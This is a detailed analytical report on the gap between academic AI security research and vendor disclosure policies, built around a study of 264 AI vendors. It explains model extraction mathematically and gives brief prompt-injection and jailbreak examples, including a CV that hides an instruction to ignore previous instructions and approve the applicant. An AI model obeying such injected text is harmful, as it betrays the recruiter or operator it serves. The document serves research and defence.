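# The gap between academic AI security research and industry disclosure practice

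## How AI flaws are published and reported, and what counts as a gap

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's maker, and eventually the public, about a security flaw that an outsider has found. Software companies have had procedures for this for decades, but the procedures for AI systems are newer than much of the research. For example, the first academic attack using model extraction, which means copying all or part of a model by querying it, appeared in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to state in their disclosure policies that they would accept reports of it, in 2023. Both dates come from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of the policies of 264 AI vendors.

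The two dates don't show whether anyone told the affected companies in 2016 (the authors did), whether the companies then changed anything, or whether real attackers ever copied a model this way. People who speak of a gap between AI security research and company practice may mean any of these things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

### The attacks

If a lender sells access to a secret credit-scoring model, a rival can copy the model by submitting invented applicants and building a copy from the scores. This attack is called model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it on commercial prediction services, using models the researchers had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying a decision tree trained on German credit data and hosted on the service BigML took 1,150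 queries and about ten minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At BigML's minimum prices, that many queries cost between 12 cents and 6 dollars, depending on the subscription.

So few queries sufficed because the services returned a confidence value along with each prediction. For a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, that value is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

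where x is the list of d input features, w the secret weights on them and β a secret constant. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are very probably enough to solve for the whole model. Decision trees needed another method, in which the attacker uses the confidence values as fingerprints for the branches. When the researchers withheld the confidence values and returned bare labels, the attack needed up to a hundred times more queries for some models, but it still worked. (The word "first" needs a little care here. Tramèr and colleagues built on an earlier method by Lowd and Meek, which recovers a simple linear classifier from its labels alone.)

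An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output, such as a spam message reworded until the filter lets it through. Not every model error is worth reporting. People expect a spam filter to miss some mail, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. Google (2023) drew a similar line in its AI bounty rules, which accept inputs that reliably fool a security control but reject wrong outputs with no feasible path to harm.

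Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an everyday example in which a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so.

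A jailbreak lets a user make a model produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock might do so when the user asks for a scene in a crime novel. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters a great deal in company policies. The prompt injection in the CV example has a victim, the recruiter, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually sees the result only in their own session.

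### Papers and vendor reports

A researcher who finds a flaw can write a paper, report it to the vendor, or do both. The paper often goes online first as a preprint, an unreviewed version that the authors can post whenever they choose. Peer reviewers then judge it for a conference, whose organisers set the deadlines and publication date. The vendor has no say in this process and may learn of the flaw when the public does.

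Researchers who report a flaw to a vendor start with its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for outsiders who report security flaws. If the company pays for valid reports, the programme is called a bug bounty. The policy lists which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, meaning the company will treat a report about them as valid, and which are out of scope. Some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules. The company's staff then triage the report, meaning they check it and rate its severity. Microsoft publishes the severity table it uses for AI systems, and also weighs how easy the flaw is to exploit. If the company accepts the report, it works on a fix and may issue an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and its remedy. The flaw may also get an entry in CVE, the public list of individual vulnerabilities,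 although Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that requesting an entry is voluntary, unpaid work.

On this route the vendor controls most of the timetable. It decides whether the report counts, how serious the flaw is and when to fix it. Some vendors commit to a fixed period such as 90 days, but Piao and colleagues found that others promise only to reply "as soon as possible". The reporter's leverage is choosing when to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had an agreed time to fix the flaw. This waiting period is called the embargo. For example, Cattell and colleagues describe how Milad Nasr and his co-authors told OpenAI privately about an attack on ChatGPT and went public only after 90 days.

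Cattell and colleagues write that if a vendor rejects a report, the submitter's only recourse is to publish and argue the case in public. That is a little too strong, since they also mention appeals at Bugcrowd and mediation at HackerOne, two companies that host bounty programmes for others. But a researcher who reports directly to a vendor may well have no other recourse.

Researchers can both report a flaw to the affected services and publish it in an academic paper. Tramèr and colleagues told the affected services about model extraction in February 2016 and presented their paper at USENIX Security, an academic conference, the same year.

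The reports discussed so far are those that AI companies receive about their own systems. AI companies also use their models to find bugs in other people's software and report them to the maintainers, who have to fix them. A company may report bugs in an exemplary way and still treat the researchers who report flaws to it badly, so its record in one role is poor evidence about its record in the other.

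### Four gaps

| Gap | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policies name an attack late | Dated versions of policies, set against the dates of papers | Reports that companies accept under general wording |
| Vendors fix a flaw late or never | Histories of single disclosures; repeat tests of the product | Unannounced changes to hosted models |
| Authors never report their attack | Disclosure statements in papers; interviews with authors | Reports that authors made and left out of the paper |
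| Papers and policies both study something other than what goes wrong in use | Incident records, set against the topics of papers and policies | Attacks that nobody noticed or that companies fixed quietly |

Reporting a flaw, covering it in a policy and fixing it do not always go together. Researchers did report model extraction to vendors, so a failure to report does not explain the seven years that passed before any policy named the attack. The code editor Cursor has a policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet Piao and colleagues note that the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its AI agent. Boucher and colleagues reported that invisible characters could mislead commercial language systems, but most of the vendors had not put in a fix at the time.

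Policy dates are the easiest of this evidence to collect and perhaps the easiest to read too much into, partly because the date depends on which document counts as the policy. Microsoft published guidance on sorting AI security issues by severity in November 2019, in a supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) to its existing rules for ordinary bugs. In August 2023 it released a public classification that named "model stealing", in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). That October it opened a bounty for the AI features of its Bing search engine, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023).

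A company's rules may also name an attack without covering everything researchers mean by it. In 2023, Google listed model theft as in scope, but only where the attacker recovers the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks without recovering the weights, and the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. A rival could use such a copy to get free predictions, but Google's rules exclude it.

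The speed of repair is harder to observe. Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, users often cannot tell which version they are using, and nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a flaw after it is fixed, as Cattell and colleagues note. When a researcher's attack stops working, the cause may be a repair, routine retraining or an unrelated update.

### Are AI flaws special?

Whether it matters that a policy doesn't mention AI depends on whether AI flaws need their own disclosure rules. Researchers disagree about this, and so do companies.

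One approach is to classify an AI flaw by its outcome alone. An attacker might steal a customer's records from a company's system through SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, or by slipping instructions to a language model. The records leak either way, so on this view the company should treat both flaws as vulnerabilities, and its existing policy already covers them. Microsoft gives this view some support. It classifies stealing a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, altering stored weights as tampering, and making a model respond slowly as denial of service. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also favours applying existing disclosure policies to AI, partly because this would make organisations more aware of weaknesses in the systems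 they adopt.

Piao and colleagues think that most vendors hold the outcome view, since 82% of their sample have no AI-specific disclosure rules. This inference is weak because 96 of the 264 vendors have no reporting channel of any kind, and a company that has never written a policy has hardly taken a position on what such a policy covers. Even Microsoft, whose old categories already covered a lot, added three new ones for AI.

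Those who give the opposing answer point out that a programmer can rewrite the faulty line behind an SQL injection, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training data and no single line is at fault. David C explains that developers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a user's input as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and should instead limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds.

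CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and that they cost money or reduce performance. It adds that the exploits tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. Some of its reasons, such as changing light and redundant sensors, apply to attacks on cameras and other sensors but not to attacks that use text, such as instructions hidden in a CV.

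Cattell and colleagues argue that the difficulty starts before repair, with deciding whether a flaw exists. No clear line separates a working model from an exploited one, and a few bad outputs may reflect a real fault or just the model's normal error rate. They therefore propose judging reports against the developer's published account of what the model is for, and having an independent panel settle disputes.

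Bieringer and colleagues take the strongest position, that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". Outsiders often cannot check a flaw without access to a model or data that the owner keeps secret, and the same attack may work on many models at once, which makes it unclear whose vulnerability it is. These are real obstacles to sharing information between companies, but "doomed" is too strong, because prompt-injection flaws in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, already have CVE entries.

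Much of this disagreement concerns different stages of handling a report. The outcome view is strongest on which reports a company should accept. It is hard to see why a company should need a new clause before it will read a report that its product leaks customer data. The view is less useful once the company has accepted the report and finds that it cannot fix the flaw. It also gives little guidance on jailbreaks and false answers, which may not harm anything that traditional security rules protect.

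British agencies have taken a position somewhere between the two. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on with the NCSC, examines how far cyber security methods can help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies thought that new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for bypassing safeguards could be useful in the way that disclosure is useful for ordinary software. This is compatible with the pessimism about prompt injection from the NCSC's David C, because a company can sensibly pay for reports of a flaw it never expects to fix completely, as long as a report can be valid without leading to a complete patch.

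## What 264 AI vendors' policies accept and exclude

The bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence of what an ordinary AI vendor will accept. For *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the published policies of 264 vendors and recorded which AI flaws each one accepts or refuses. The paper, accepted for USENIX Security 2026, is another version of the study that supplied the policy dates for model extraction. Its data end in August 2025.

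### The sample and the coding

Many firms call themselves AI companies while using very little AI, so the researchers used product lists from Gartner instead of firms' own descriptions. Gartner is a market-research firm whose customers use the lists to choose software. The researchers picked nine categories, including general-purpose models, chatbot platforms, coding assistants, software-testing tools and data-science platforms. After they merged entries for companies with several products, 264 vendors remained. The sample includes Google and OpenAI, but also Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank.

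The study largely omits smaller firms that add someone else's model to a simple product. Its preliminary look at these firms suggests that their policies do not yet mention AI flaws, so the study's figures probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

For each vendor, the authors looked for a security.txt file, a standard website file with instructions for reporting security problems. They also searched three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr), the wider web and the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents, and no reporting channel for 96 vendors. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

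They then divided each policy into up to 15 elements, such as the products in scope, the instructions for submitting a report and the safe harbour. Twelve elements came from Walshe and Simpson's scheme for ordinary disclosure policies. The Edinburgh group added elements for contact channels and response times, and split the legal element in two to count safe harbours separately.

For the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI, the authors went further and cut the relevant passages into 422 units, each expressing one idea. They gave each unit a code such as "separate pricing" or "excluded vulnerability categories". To check that the codes were clear, two of them independently coded the same 100 units and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

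κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the two coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.816. If they would have agreed on 20 of the 100 units by chance, for example, this kappa means that they agreed on about 85. The first author coded the other 322 units alone. A high kappa shows that two members of the same team read the policies alike, but outsiders might have drawn the categories differently. The authors have published their data, so others can recode the policies.

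### Which vendors can receive a report

About 40% of the 264 vendors run a bug bounty, and 16% run a disclosure programme that doesn't pay. Another 21 vendors (8%) give only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 96 (36%) have no reporting channel. Around a quarter of those 96 publish something about their security, but the rest, 27% of the whole sample, publish nothing about it.

Piao and colleagues compare the share of AI vendors with some disclosure channel (64%) to the share of Fortune 100 companies with a bug bounty (72%). Comparing bug bounties alone would be fairer and would show a much larger gap, since 40% of the AI vendors run one. But the Fortune 100 are the biggest American companies by revenue, which makes them a hard standard for a group that includes many young firms.

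Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mention AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Among model providers, the companies that develop the underlying models, 48% do, and only 8% have no disclosure channel. Data-science and machine-learning platforms do worst, with 68% lacking a channel. According to the paper, this is a little less worrying than it sounds, because many of these platforms are much harder for an attacker to reach than a public chatbot.

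### Policies that mention AI

Vendors that mention AI also tend to have fuller policies in other respects.

| What the policy contains | Policies that mention AI | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Products in scope | 88% | 49% |
| Flaws that do not qualify | 79% | 41% |
| Rules of engagement for testers | 73% | 39% |
| How the vendor sets rewards | 69% | 56% |
| A safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| A commitment on response times | 65% | 31% |

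(For flaws that do not qualify, the authors' text gives 38% instead of 41%. This is probably a slip, since 38 is the difference between the two columns.)

The percentages in the right-hand column may be too high. If they covered all 120 policies that don't mention AI, the percentages for the full set of 15 elements would imply a total of nearly 1,400 elements, but the reported total is 1,011. The column probably leaves out vendors that publish little more than an email address, and few of those are likely to promise a safe harbour.

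Policies that cover AI tend to be better overall, but this doesn't show that adding AI improves the rest of a policy. A company with an experienced security team and a legal department will probably write a safe harbour, promise a reply by some date and consider AI flaws. About a third of the policies that cover AI still lack a safe harbour. The rules for testers can also be hard to follow. One vendor forbids any action that could harm its language-model systems, but a researcher may not know whether an attack is harmful until she tries it.

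Only 33 vendors publish what they will pay for an AI flaw. Twenty use the same price list for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine usually offer more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because they class their AI products as core assets, and four offer less. The paper suggests that those four may expect less harm from AI flaws or think them easier to find. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeds its top reward for an ordinary one.

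Most vendors with public prices offer the same rewards for AI flaws as for other flaws. Among those that distinguish, nine offer more for AI flaws and four offer less, so the paper's summary that vendors more often reward AI flaws at higher levels is accurate. These are advertised prices, and a company can offer a large reward and then reject nearly every report.

### Which flaws are in scope

The paper sorts the AI flaws named in the policies into three groups. System flaws are defined by their outcome, such as one customer reading another's data. Model flaws are attacks on the model itself, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and inference attacks (working out facts about the training data from the model's answers). Feature flaws concern what the model produces, such as hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

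The table below is rebuilt from the authors' counts. The last column assumes that no vendor appears twice in the same row.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Vendors that do not name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 255 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 256 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 258 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 259 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 262 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 262 |
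| *All system flaws* | *29* | *3* | |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 250 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 254 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 257 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 258 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 259 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 | 259 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 253 |
| *All model flaws* | *40* | *18* | |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 242 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 255 |
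| Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 259 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 257 |
| Other | 3 | 4 | |
| *All feature flaws* | *25* | *25* | |

These counts add up to 140 mentions, although the paper's text gives 138. The text also gives two different acceptance rates each for harmful output (42% and 45%) and hallucination (14% and 17%). The counts support 45% for harmful output (10 of 22) and 14% for hallucination (1 of 7).

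These acceptance rates cover only the vendors that mention each attack. Of the 11 vendors that mention jailbreaks, three accept them, which is 27% of that group but about 1% of the full sample. Of the other 253 vendors, 96 have no disclosure channel and 157 have one but leave researchers to guess whether it accepts jailbreak reports. The 90% rate for model extraction represents only nine vendors. Prompt injection is the attack that the largest number of vendors accept by name, and only ten do.

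With so few mentions, a single company can also change a percentage substantially. If one of the six vendors that exclude hallucinations started accepting them, the acceptance rate would double to 29%.

The broad pattern probably still holds. Vendors accept system flaws in 29 of 32 mentions, but accept jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucination in only 14 of 40. Those last three rows contain more than half of the exclusions in the table.

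Some of this difference comes from wording, because the rows overlap. Suppose an instruction hidden in a document makes a company's AI assistant send one customer's files to another. A researcher could report this as unauthorised data access, which no vendor in the sample excludes, or as prompt injection, which four exclude. One vendor handles the overlap by accepting a flaw only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Researchers would therefore do well to describe the damage before the technique.

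The table is also better evidence about companies that build models than about the much larger number that build products on them. Model providers account for 79% of the mentions of system flaws, 59% for model flaws and 56% for feature flaws.

### Why vendors exclude flaws

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons that vendors give for excluding AI flaws. The most common, with eight cases, is that the reporter cannot show enough impact. Asana, for example, excludes flaws with no measurable effect on security. In seven cases the vendor considers the behaviour normal for a language model, as Skyscanner does with some issues. Five vendors, including Meta, exclude results that cannot be reproduced consistently. Four, including GitHub, accept the risk because they consider it low. OpenAI and one other vendor say they cannot patch the flaw.

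Vendors cite a flaw being unfixable less often than any other reason for excluding it, which is surprising given how much attention unfixable flaws get in debates about AI security. The count may be too low, because vendors can have several reasons and state only one. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks both because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. Whether a company should refuse reports of a flaw because it cannot fix it is a separate question, and it matters most for the largest developers.

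A better demonstration may overcome some of these objections, such as when the vendor doubts the impact or cannot reproduce the result, and several vendors make exceptions on those grounds. The travel company Priceline, for instance, reviews AI reports case by case and will pay for a flaw that someone can exploit in a meaningful way. Better evidence is much less likely to help when a vendor regards the behaviour as normal, since it would only confirm that the model does what the vendor expects. Other vendors list excluded flaws without giving reasons.

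### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

The authors group the vendors into three profiles, which they call proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive vendors all address AI flaws in some way, but some welcome reports much more than others. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively encourage them. All nine specify which AI products researchers may test, and most explain or give examples of the flaws they want reported. Some also provide practical help. Skyscanner, for example, publishes a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

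Another 29 proactive vendors, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policies, usually as a list with little explanation. The workplace search company Glean, for example, lists "data exfiltration" and "insecure output handling". Researchers can learn something from a bare list, but it may also work against them. The software company Atlassian treats any AI issue it has not listed as ineligible, so a new type of attack is out of scope until the company updates its list. By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tells researchers that its categories are not exhaustive.

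The last eight proactive vendors exclude AI issues from their reward programmes and take reports of them through a web form, an email address or a button in the app. They include OpenAI, GitHub and Brave, a web browser maker that does not regard problems with models as valid vulnerabilities. None of the eight pays for reports sent this way. "Proactive" seems too strong a word for this approach, although a safety team that reads such reports may do more good than a bounty programme that rejects them.

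The 115 silent vendors, including Zoom, Samsung and Cursor, have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Of these, 49 host their programmes on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Both platforms have added the OWASP Foundation's list of common language-model risks to the categories researchers choose from when they submit a report. A researcher can therefore file a report under an AI category without knowing whether the vendor considers it in scope.

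Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 have no disclosure channel and only seven explicitly reject AI reports. Tripadvisor declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot. Nubank describes its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary. The figure of 103 is not evidence that 39% of AI vendors are hostile to AI security research.

The profiles also don't quite match the headline figure of 48 vendors that mention AI. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, which would raise the share only slightly, from 18% to 20%.

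### What the policies leave out

Cursor patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws, so such an omission is weak evidence of what a company does with a report. Other vendors whose policies don't mention AI would presumably also fix a serious AI flaw if someone reported it. The omission mainly affects researchers, who have to decide whether to spend weeks on a report without knowing if the company wants it.

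Ten vendors run private programmes whose scope is visible only to invited researchers. Others test their own systems or hire specialists to attack them, and the study could not measure either. A company with no public channel may therefore be careful about security, even though outsiders have no way to report problems to it.

The opposite error is also possible, because a vendor can list prompt injection as in scope and then dismiss most reports of it as too minor. Checking for this would require the vendor's records of which reports it received, accepted and paid for, and policy documents don't contain them.

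### Later counts

The data are more than a year old, and no one seems to have done a comparable count since. Piao and colleagues repeated the main percentages on a poster in June 2026 without adding new data. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, relies on the Edinburgh study for its account of vendors' policies.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an update. It examined 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. As of the end of 2025, 18 of the 30 (60%) had a bug bounty or a disclosure programme, close to the 56% of vendors in the Edinburgh study. The comparison is rough because the index counts products, several of them from the same company, and favours well-known ones. The index also does not show which flaws those programmes accept.

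*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large model developers on what they disclose, including whether they run a public bounty that covers their model. OpenAI met this criterion and Anthropic did not. The Edinburgh study suggests nearly the reverse: it lists OpenAI among the vendors that send AI issues to a separate channel and quotes Anthropic as an example of active encouragement. The two assessments may have relied on different documents or dates, and an invitation-only programme would not count as a public bounty. Judging a company by a single study's label is risky.

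Any count of vendors is also limited because it gives Google the same weight as a small maker of testing tools. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that builds on one of these models often cannot fix a flaw in it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report. Either approach works only if the developer accepts the report, so the policies of these three companies affect many more products than their own.

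## How long policies took to name published attacks

A count of policies from August 2025 shows which AI flaws vendors accept, but not how long after researchers published the attacks vendors began accepting them. Piao and colleagues therefore also checked older versions of the policies. Their dates give the policy lag, the time from the first publication of a type of attack to its first mention in a vendor's disclosure policy. The lag is seven years for model extraction. For prompt injection, it could be nearly two years or negative, depending on which dates are correct.

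### Dating the changes

The history covers the 48 vendors whose current policies mention AI. The researchers collected old versions of the policies from the Internet Archive and from bounty platforms' changelogs. A script compared the versions and marked the sections that differed. For two vendors without archived pages, the researchers estimated the dates from public announcements. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors.

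Archived copies often give only a range of dates for a policy change. If the archive copied a page in January and June, and only the June copy mentions AI, the company could have made the change at any time in between. An error of a few months matters much more for a lag of seven months, which is one of the candidate figures for prompt injection, than for a lag of seven years.

The method may also miss some early mentions. It leaves out vendors that mentioned AI and later deleted the passage. Its keywords come from recent glossaries, so it might not pick up an old policy that invited reports of ways to bypass a spam filter without calling the filter AI. Both problems would make vendors look slower than they were, by an unknown amount.

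### From one exclusion to a rush of updates

| Period | Vendors that changed their AI rules | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | Tripadvisor excludes its AI product in December |
| 2020 | 1 | Asana says it will consider prompt injection (the date is doubtful) |
| 2021–2022 | 3 | Coveo, Sendbird and Dropbox, mostly additions to scope and exclusions |
| 2023 | 7 | Five accept AI reports for the first time or widen their rules; two set or refine rewards and severity ratings |
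| 2024 | At least 20 | Thirteen add AI flaws to their scope; nine refine existing AI rules |
| 2025, to August | More than 15 | Seven address AI flaws for the first time |

The first vendor to mention AI did so to refuse reports. Exclusions remained common afterwards. Of all changes, 19% narrowed what a vendor accepts and 38% widened it. A short policy lag therefore means only that a vendor had taken a position, not that it welcomed the research.

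By the end of 2022, only five of the 264 vendors (about 2%) had mentioned AI in their policies. These were a travel site and four companies that sell software for work management, search, messaging and file storage. None was a major developer of language models. The major developers first mentioned AI in 2023 and then revised their rules often. Microsoft made more AI-related changes than any other vendor, mostly to its rewards.

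The yearly figures account for at most 34 of the 46 vendors that made changes. Five vendors mentioned AI before 2023, at most seven first did so in 2023, and the paper counts fifteen first inclusions in 2024 and seven in 2025. Some of the remaining vendors may have added an AI product to their scope without naming any AI flaw, which the paper may not have counted as a first inclusion. The series also ends too early to include OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which accepts reports of text that reliably hijacks a victim's AI agent.

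### Seven years for model extraction

Tramèr and colleagues published their model extraction attack in 2016, and the first vendors to say they would accept reports of it did so in 2023. This seven-year lag depends on which dates are chosen. Starting from Lowd and Meek's earlier method would make it longer. Piao and colleagues also note that academics were already asking whether machine learning could be secure in 2006, twelve years before any policy in the sample mentioned AI. A broader definition of a policy might shorten the lag, since Microsoft published guidance on rating AI flaws in 2019.

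Model extraction is still the better of the study's two cases. Nine of the ten vendors that name it accept reports of it, and companies had a selfish reason to want these reports because a copied model is a loss to the vendor. The attack was not obscure either, since model extraction and inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) together made up a quarter of the AI security papers the study counted at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024.

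General wording is also less likely to have covered model extraction. The 2016 experiments used only ordinary queries, so a security team with a policy about unauthorised access could reasonably have rejected a report of the attack. When Google and Microsoft named it, they probably gave researchers information that was missing from the old rules.

Whether seven years was too long is a harder question, and Piao and colleagues conclude only that vendors "could have perhaps moved faster". A company with no AI product in 2016 had no reason to mention attacks on one. For a single vendor, a fairer measure would start the clock at whichever came later, the attack or the product:

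lag = date of first mention − max(date of publication, date of product launch)

Suppose a company launched its first model in January 2023 and named model extraction in January 2025. Its lag is more than eight years counted from the attack's publication, but two years counted from the launch. Counting from launch would matter for many of the young companies in the sample, but would change little for Google and Microsoft, which already sold machine-learning services in 2016.

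### Prompt injection and the Asana note

For prompt injection, Piao and colleagues measure the lag from a paper that Wallace and colleagues put online in August 2019. It describes "universal adversarial triggers", short strings of text that push a language model towards an output the attacker wants. The lag ends with a note in the bug bounty of Asana, which makes work-management software. Piao and colleagues date the note to June 2020 in one part of their paper and to March 2020 in another, so the lag is either ten months or seven.

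The starting point is doubtful because triggers differ somewhat from prompt injections. Triggers tend to look like gibberish, and researchers find them by searching for strings that happen to affect a model, whereas a job applicant who hides a prompt injection in his CV writes an instruction in English. Piao and colleagues concede that the earlier research was "less directly analogous" to the flaws that vendors later named.

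Security writers usually date the term "prompt injection", in its present sense, to 2022. Piao and colleagues themselves say that people discussed the attack widely only after ChatGPT's release late that year. If we count from then, Asana named prompt injection more than two years before most people had heard of it.

The note's wording makes this hard to believe. In an archived July 2024 copy of the bounty page, Asana offers to consider prompt injection if it measurably affects the company's security and does more than manipulate the model. The wording was the same in February 2025, when the page also linked to descriptions of Asana's AI features. The note is clearly about AI, and it makes sense only if Asana's users can reach an AI model through the product. In March 2020, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3, which first made such products practical for many companies.

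The later copies clarify what the note means but don't establish when Asana wrote it. If Asana did publish it in 2020, the company was remarkably far-sighted, but one case is little evidence about the other 263 companies.

The 2020 page might instead have used the same heading for something unrelated to language models, such as an attacker inserting text into the box that prompts a user for a password. The words Piao and colleagues quote from the note, "consider submissions of this type", would fit either meaning. If the note was about ordinary software, it doesn't belong in the series.

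It seems at least as likely that the date is wrong. Archived web pages sometimes load part of their content from a later version, so new wording appears under an old date. If that happened here, Asana may have added the note at any time up to July 2024, less than two years after prompt injection became widely known.

| Attack | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Google and Microsoft, 2023 | 7 years |
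| Prompt injection | Wallace and colleagues, August 2019 | Asana, March 2020 | 7 months |
| Prompt injection | Wallace and colleagues, August 2019 | Asana, June 2020 | 10 months |
| Prompt injection | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Asana, March or June 2020 | Less than zero |
| Prompt injection | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Asana, by July 2024 | Under 2 years |

The timeline also changes if either 2020 date is wrong or the 2020 note was not about AI. Asana is the only vendor in the sample that seems to have accepted any AI flaw by name before 2021. Without Asana, the only AI rule in the first two years of the series is Tripadvisor's refusal.

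Every version of the prompt injection lag is much shorter than seven years, so the contrast with model extraction holds despite the doubts about Asana. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors may have become more responsive. A simpler explanation is that most of the vendors that mention AI wrote their first AI rules between 2023 and 2025. A company that listed the AI flaws it would accept in 2024 probably included old and new attacks together. Its lag would be eight years for an attack from 2016 and two years for an attack from 2022, even though it addressed both at the same time. A better test of responsiveness would use an attack that researchers first published after many vendors already had AI rules.

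Naming prompt injection may also have changed less than naming model extraction did. Asana requires reports of prompt injection to show a measurable effect on its security, and its bounty already paid for flaws with such effects. The note is mainly useful for telling researchers not to send examples of the model merely behaving oddly. Asana also forbids researchers to publish anything they find through the programme, which would deter many academics however early the company named the attack.

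### Most vendors have no lag yet

Both calculations use the first vendor to name an attack, which by definition has the shortest lag in the sample, so a typical vendor takes longer. The median lag across all 264 vendors is still unknown because 82% of them had not mentioned AI at all by August 2025, and their lags are still growing.

Even after excluding the 96 vendors without a reporting channel, only 48 of the remaining 168 (29%) mention AI, and far fewer name a particular attack.

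When a vendor has not yet named an attack, its full lag is unknown, and statisticians call such cases censored. Averaging only the lags of vendors that have named an attack would make the industry look quicker than it is. The median lag for model extraction, counted from 2016, had already passed eight years by August 2025.

The share of vendors that had accepted an attack after a given time is a more informative measure. No vendor had accepted model extraction before 2023, when at least two (0.8%) did. By August 2025, nine (3.4%) had. Ten vendors (3.8%) had accepted prompt injection less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The newer attack therefore caught up with the older one in about a third of the time, although vendors' general rush to write AI rules may also explain this.

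Some of the remaining vendors may never have a reason to mention model extraction, because they build on someone else's model and have none of their own to steal. Treating all the remaining vendors as indefinitely late would be unfair to these companies, but excluding all of them would be too generous to the vendors that do have models to protect.

### Comparing the growth of policies, incidents and papers

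Piao and colleagues also try to measure the delay without relying on any one attack. They compare the policy data with reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with papers from four security conferences. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of the AI mentions in policies, but only 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. They take this to mean that vendors were slower to respond.

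The three datasets cover different periods, so their percentages are hard to compare. If the papers had come out at an even rate from 2020 to 2024, any two of those five years would account for 40% of them. The table compares each actual share with the share an even rate would produce.

| Data | Period | Actual share in 2023–2024 | Share at an even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mentions in policies | December 2018 to August 2025 | 70% | 30% |
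| Incidents | 2011 to 2024 | 45% | 14% |
| Papers | 2020 to 2024 | 46% | 40% |

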